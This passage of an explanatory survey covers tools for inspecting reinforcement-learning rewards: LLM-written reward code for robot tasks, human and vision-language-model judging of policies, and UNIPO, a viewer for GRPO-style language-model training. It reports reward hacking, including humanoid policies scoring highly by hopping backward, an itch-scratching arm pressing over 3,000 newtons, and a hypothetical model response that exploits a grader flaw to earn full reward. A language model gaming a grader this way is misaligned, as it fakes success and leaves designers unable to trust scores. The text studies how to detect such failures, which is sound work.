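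The researchers measured the distance between each generated reward and the benchmark's own expert-written reward, after removing the effects of shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with the agents' performance. A designer who compares generated code with an expert's reward would therefore learn little about which agent will do better.

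### High scores and 3,000 newtons

Two of BIRD's researchers watched 257 clips and rated how completely each agent did its task and how naturally it moved. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores for robot arms (0.78) but poorly for assistance (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). They rated nine humanoid policies low for naturalness even though these policies earned at least 75% of the available reward. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops facing backward and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much.

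In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that scored well on the benchmark's reward at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Neither a human viewer nor a vision-language model can see force in a video. A chart of contact force over time, like the fan charts in MDPvis, would have shown it.

The vision-language judge was also least accurate for the best policies. On high-scoring clips, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice as much as the human ratings did. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets its least reliable guidance once its agents perform well. The judge also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they checked the clips themselves.

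RF-Agent, ERA-U and the standard version of Eureka can finish a search without a person looking at anything, then give the designer a reward and a score. Where component records exist, the program sends them to the language model as numbers instead of plotting them for the designer. REvolve and ICPL show people videos, which is how the volunteer found the two-legged jump, but people judging videos would probably miss the faulty spin penalty if the agent turned the object slowly. The code is available in every case, but the human studies described here didn't ask anyone to find mistakes in it. A sensible display would show each component's formula next to a plot of its values, along with videos of the agent and charts of quantities that a camera can't capture, such as force.

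### UNIPO: from a training curve to one word

Language models can also be the agents that reinforcement learning trains. In one common form, the model writes a group of responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a reward, and an algorithm makes the words of better responses more likely. UNIPO, a web page by Cho and colleagues, shows this process for five algorithms: REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

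The tool has three linked views. The first draws a whole training run as a circle, with up to four rings for measures such as reward and response length. Clicking on a step opens the second view, which shows the prompts and responses from that step. Each token, a word or part of a word, is green if the next update will make it more likely and pink if less likely. Clicking on a token opens the third view, which shows the algorithm's formula with that token's numbers filled in.

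In GRPO, the main part of the formula is the importance ratio multiplied by the advantage. The importance ratio is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The advantage compares a response's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If the rewards for four responses are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the correct responses each have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four rewards are 1, every advantage is 0. Cho and colleagues show this in a real run on mathematics problems, where every response to an easy problem at step 242 gave the correct answer, 17, and received a reward of 1. The tokens were white because the model had nothing to learn from responses that all did equally well. A student who expects the algorithm to reinforce every correct answer can trace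 the lack of reinforcement back to the zero advantage.

UNIPO lets users choose the measures, step, token and algorithm, and view two algorithms' formulas side by side with the differences highlighted. Users can also load their own training logs and add new algorithms. UNIPO reads logs of finished steps, so changing a setting doesn't retrain the model. It also has no control for editing the reward.

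Cho and colleagues have so far illustrated UNIPO's usefulness with two hypothetical scenarios, in which a professor teaches GRPO and a researcher chooses between DAPO and Dr. GRPO. These show what a user could do with the tool, but not whether students understand more after using it or whether researchers choose better algorithms.

### What a grader's mistake would look like

UNIPO displays the reward each response received and its effect on every token, but not the rule that produced the reward. Suppose all four responses to a problem are wrong, but one exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. That response has an advantage of 1.73, so the view colours its tokens as it would those of a correct answer. A user can find the mistake by reading the response and checking the arithmetic, but not from the colours and the rising reward alone.

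Logs like these would also let a designer test a change to the grader before retraining. If the designer corrects the grader and rescores the four stored responses, they all receive 0 and every advantage becomes 0. The designer can see that the update no longer reinforces the false answer, and can look for other groups in which the correction reverses the colours. But as with rescoring old rollouts after a reward edit, the designer still has to train again, because the updated model might learn another kind of response that the corrected grader wrongly rewards.
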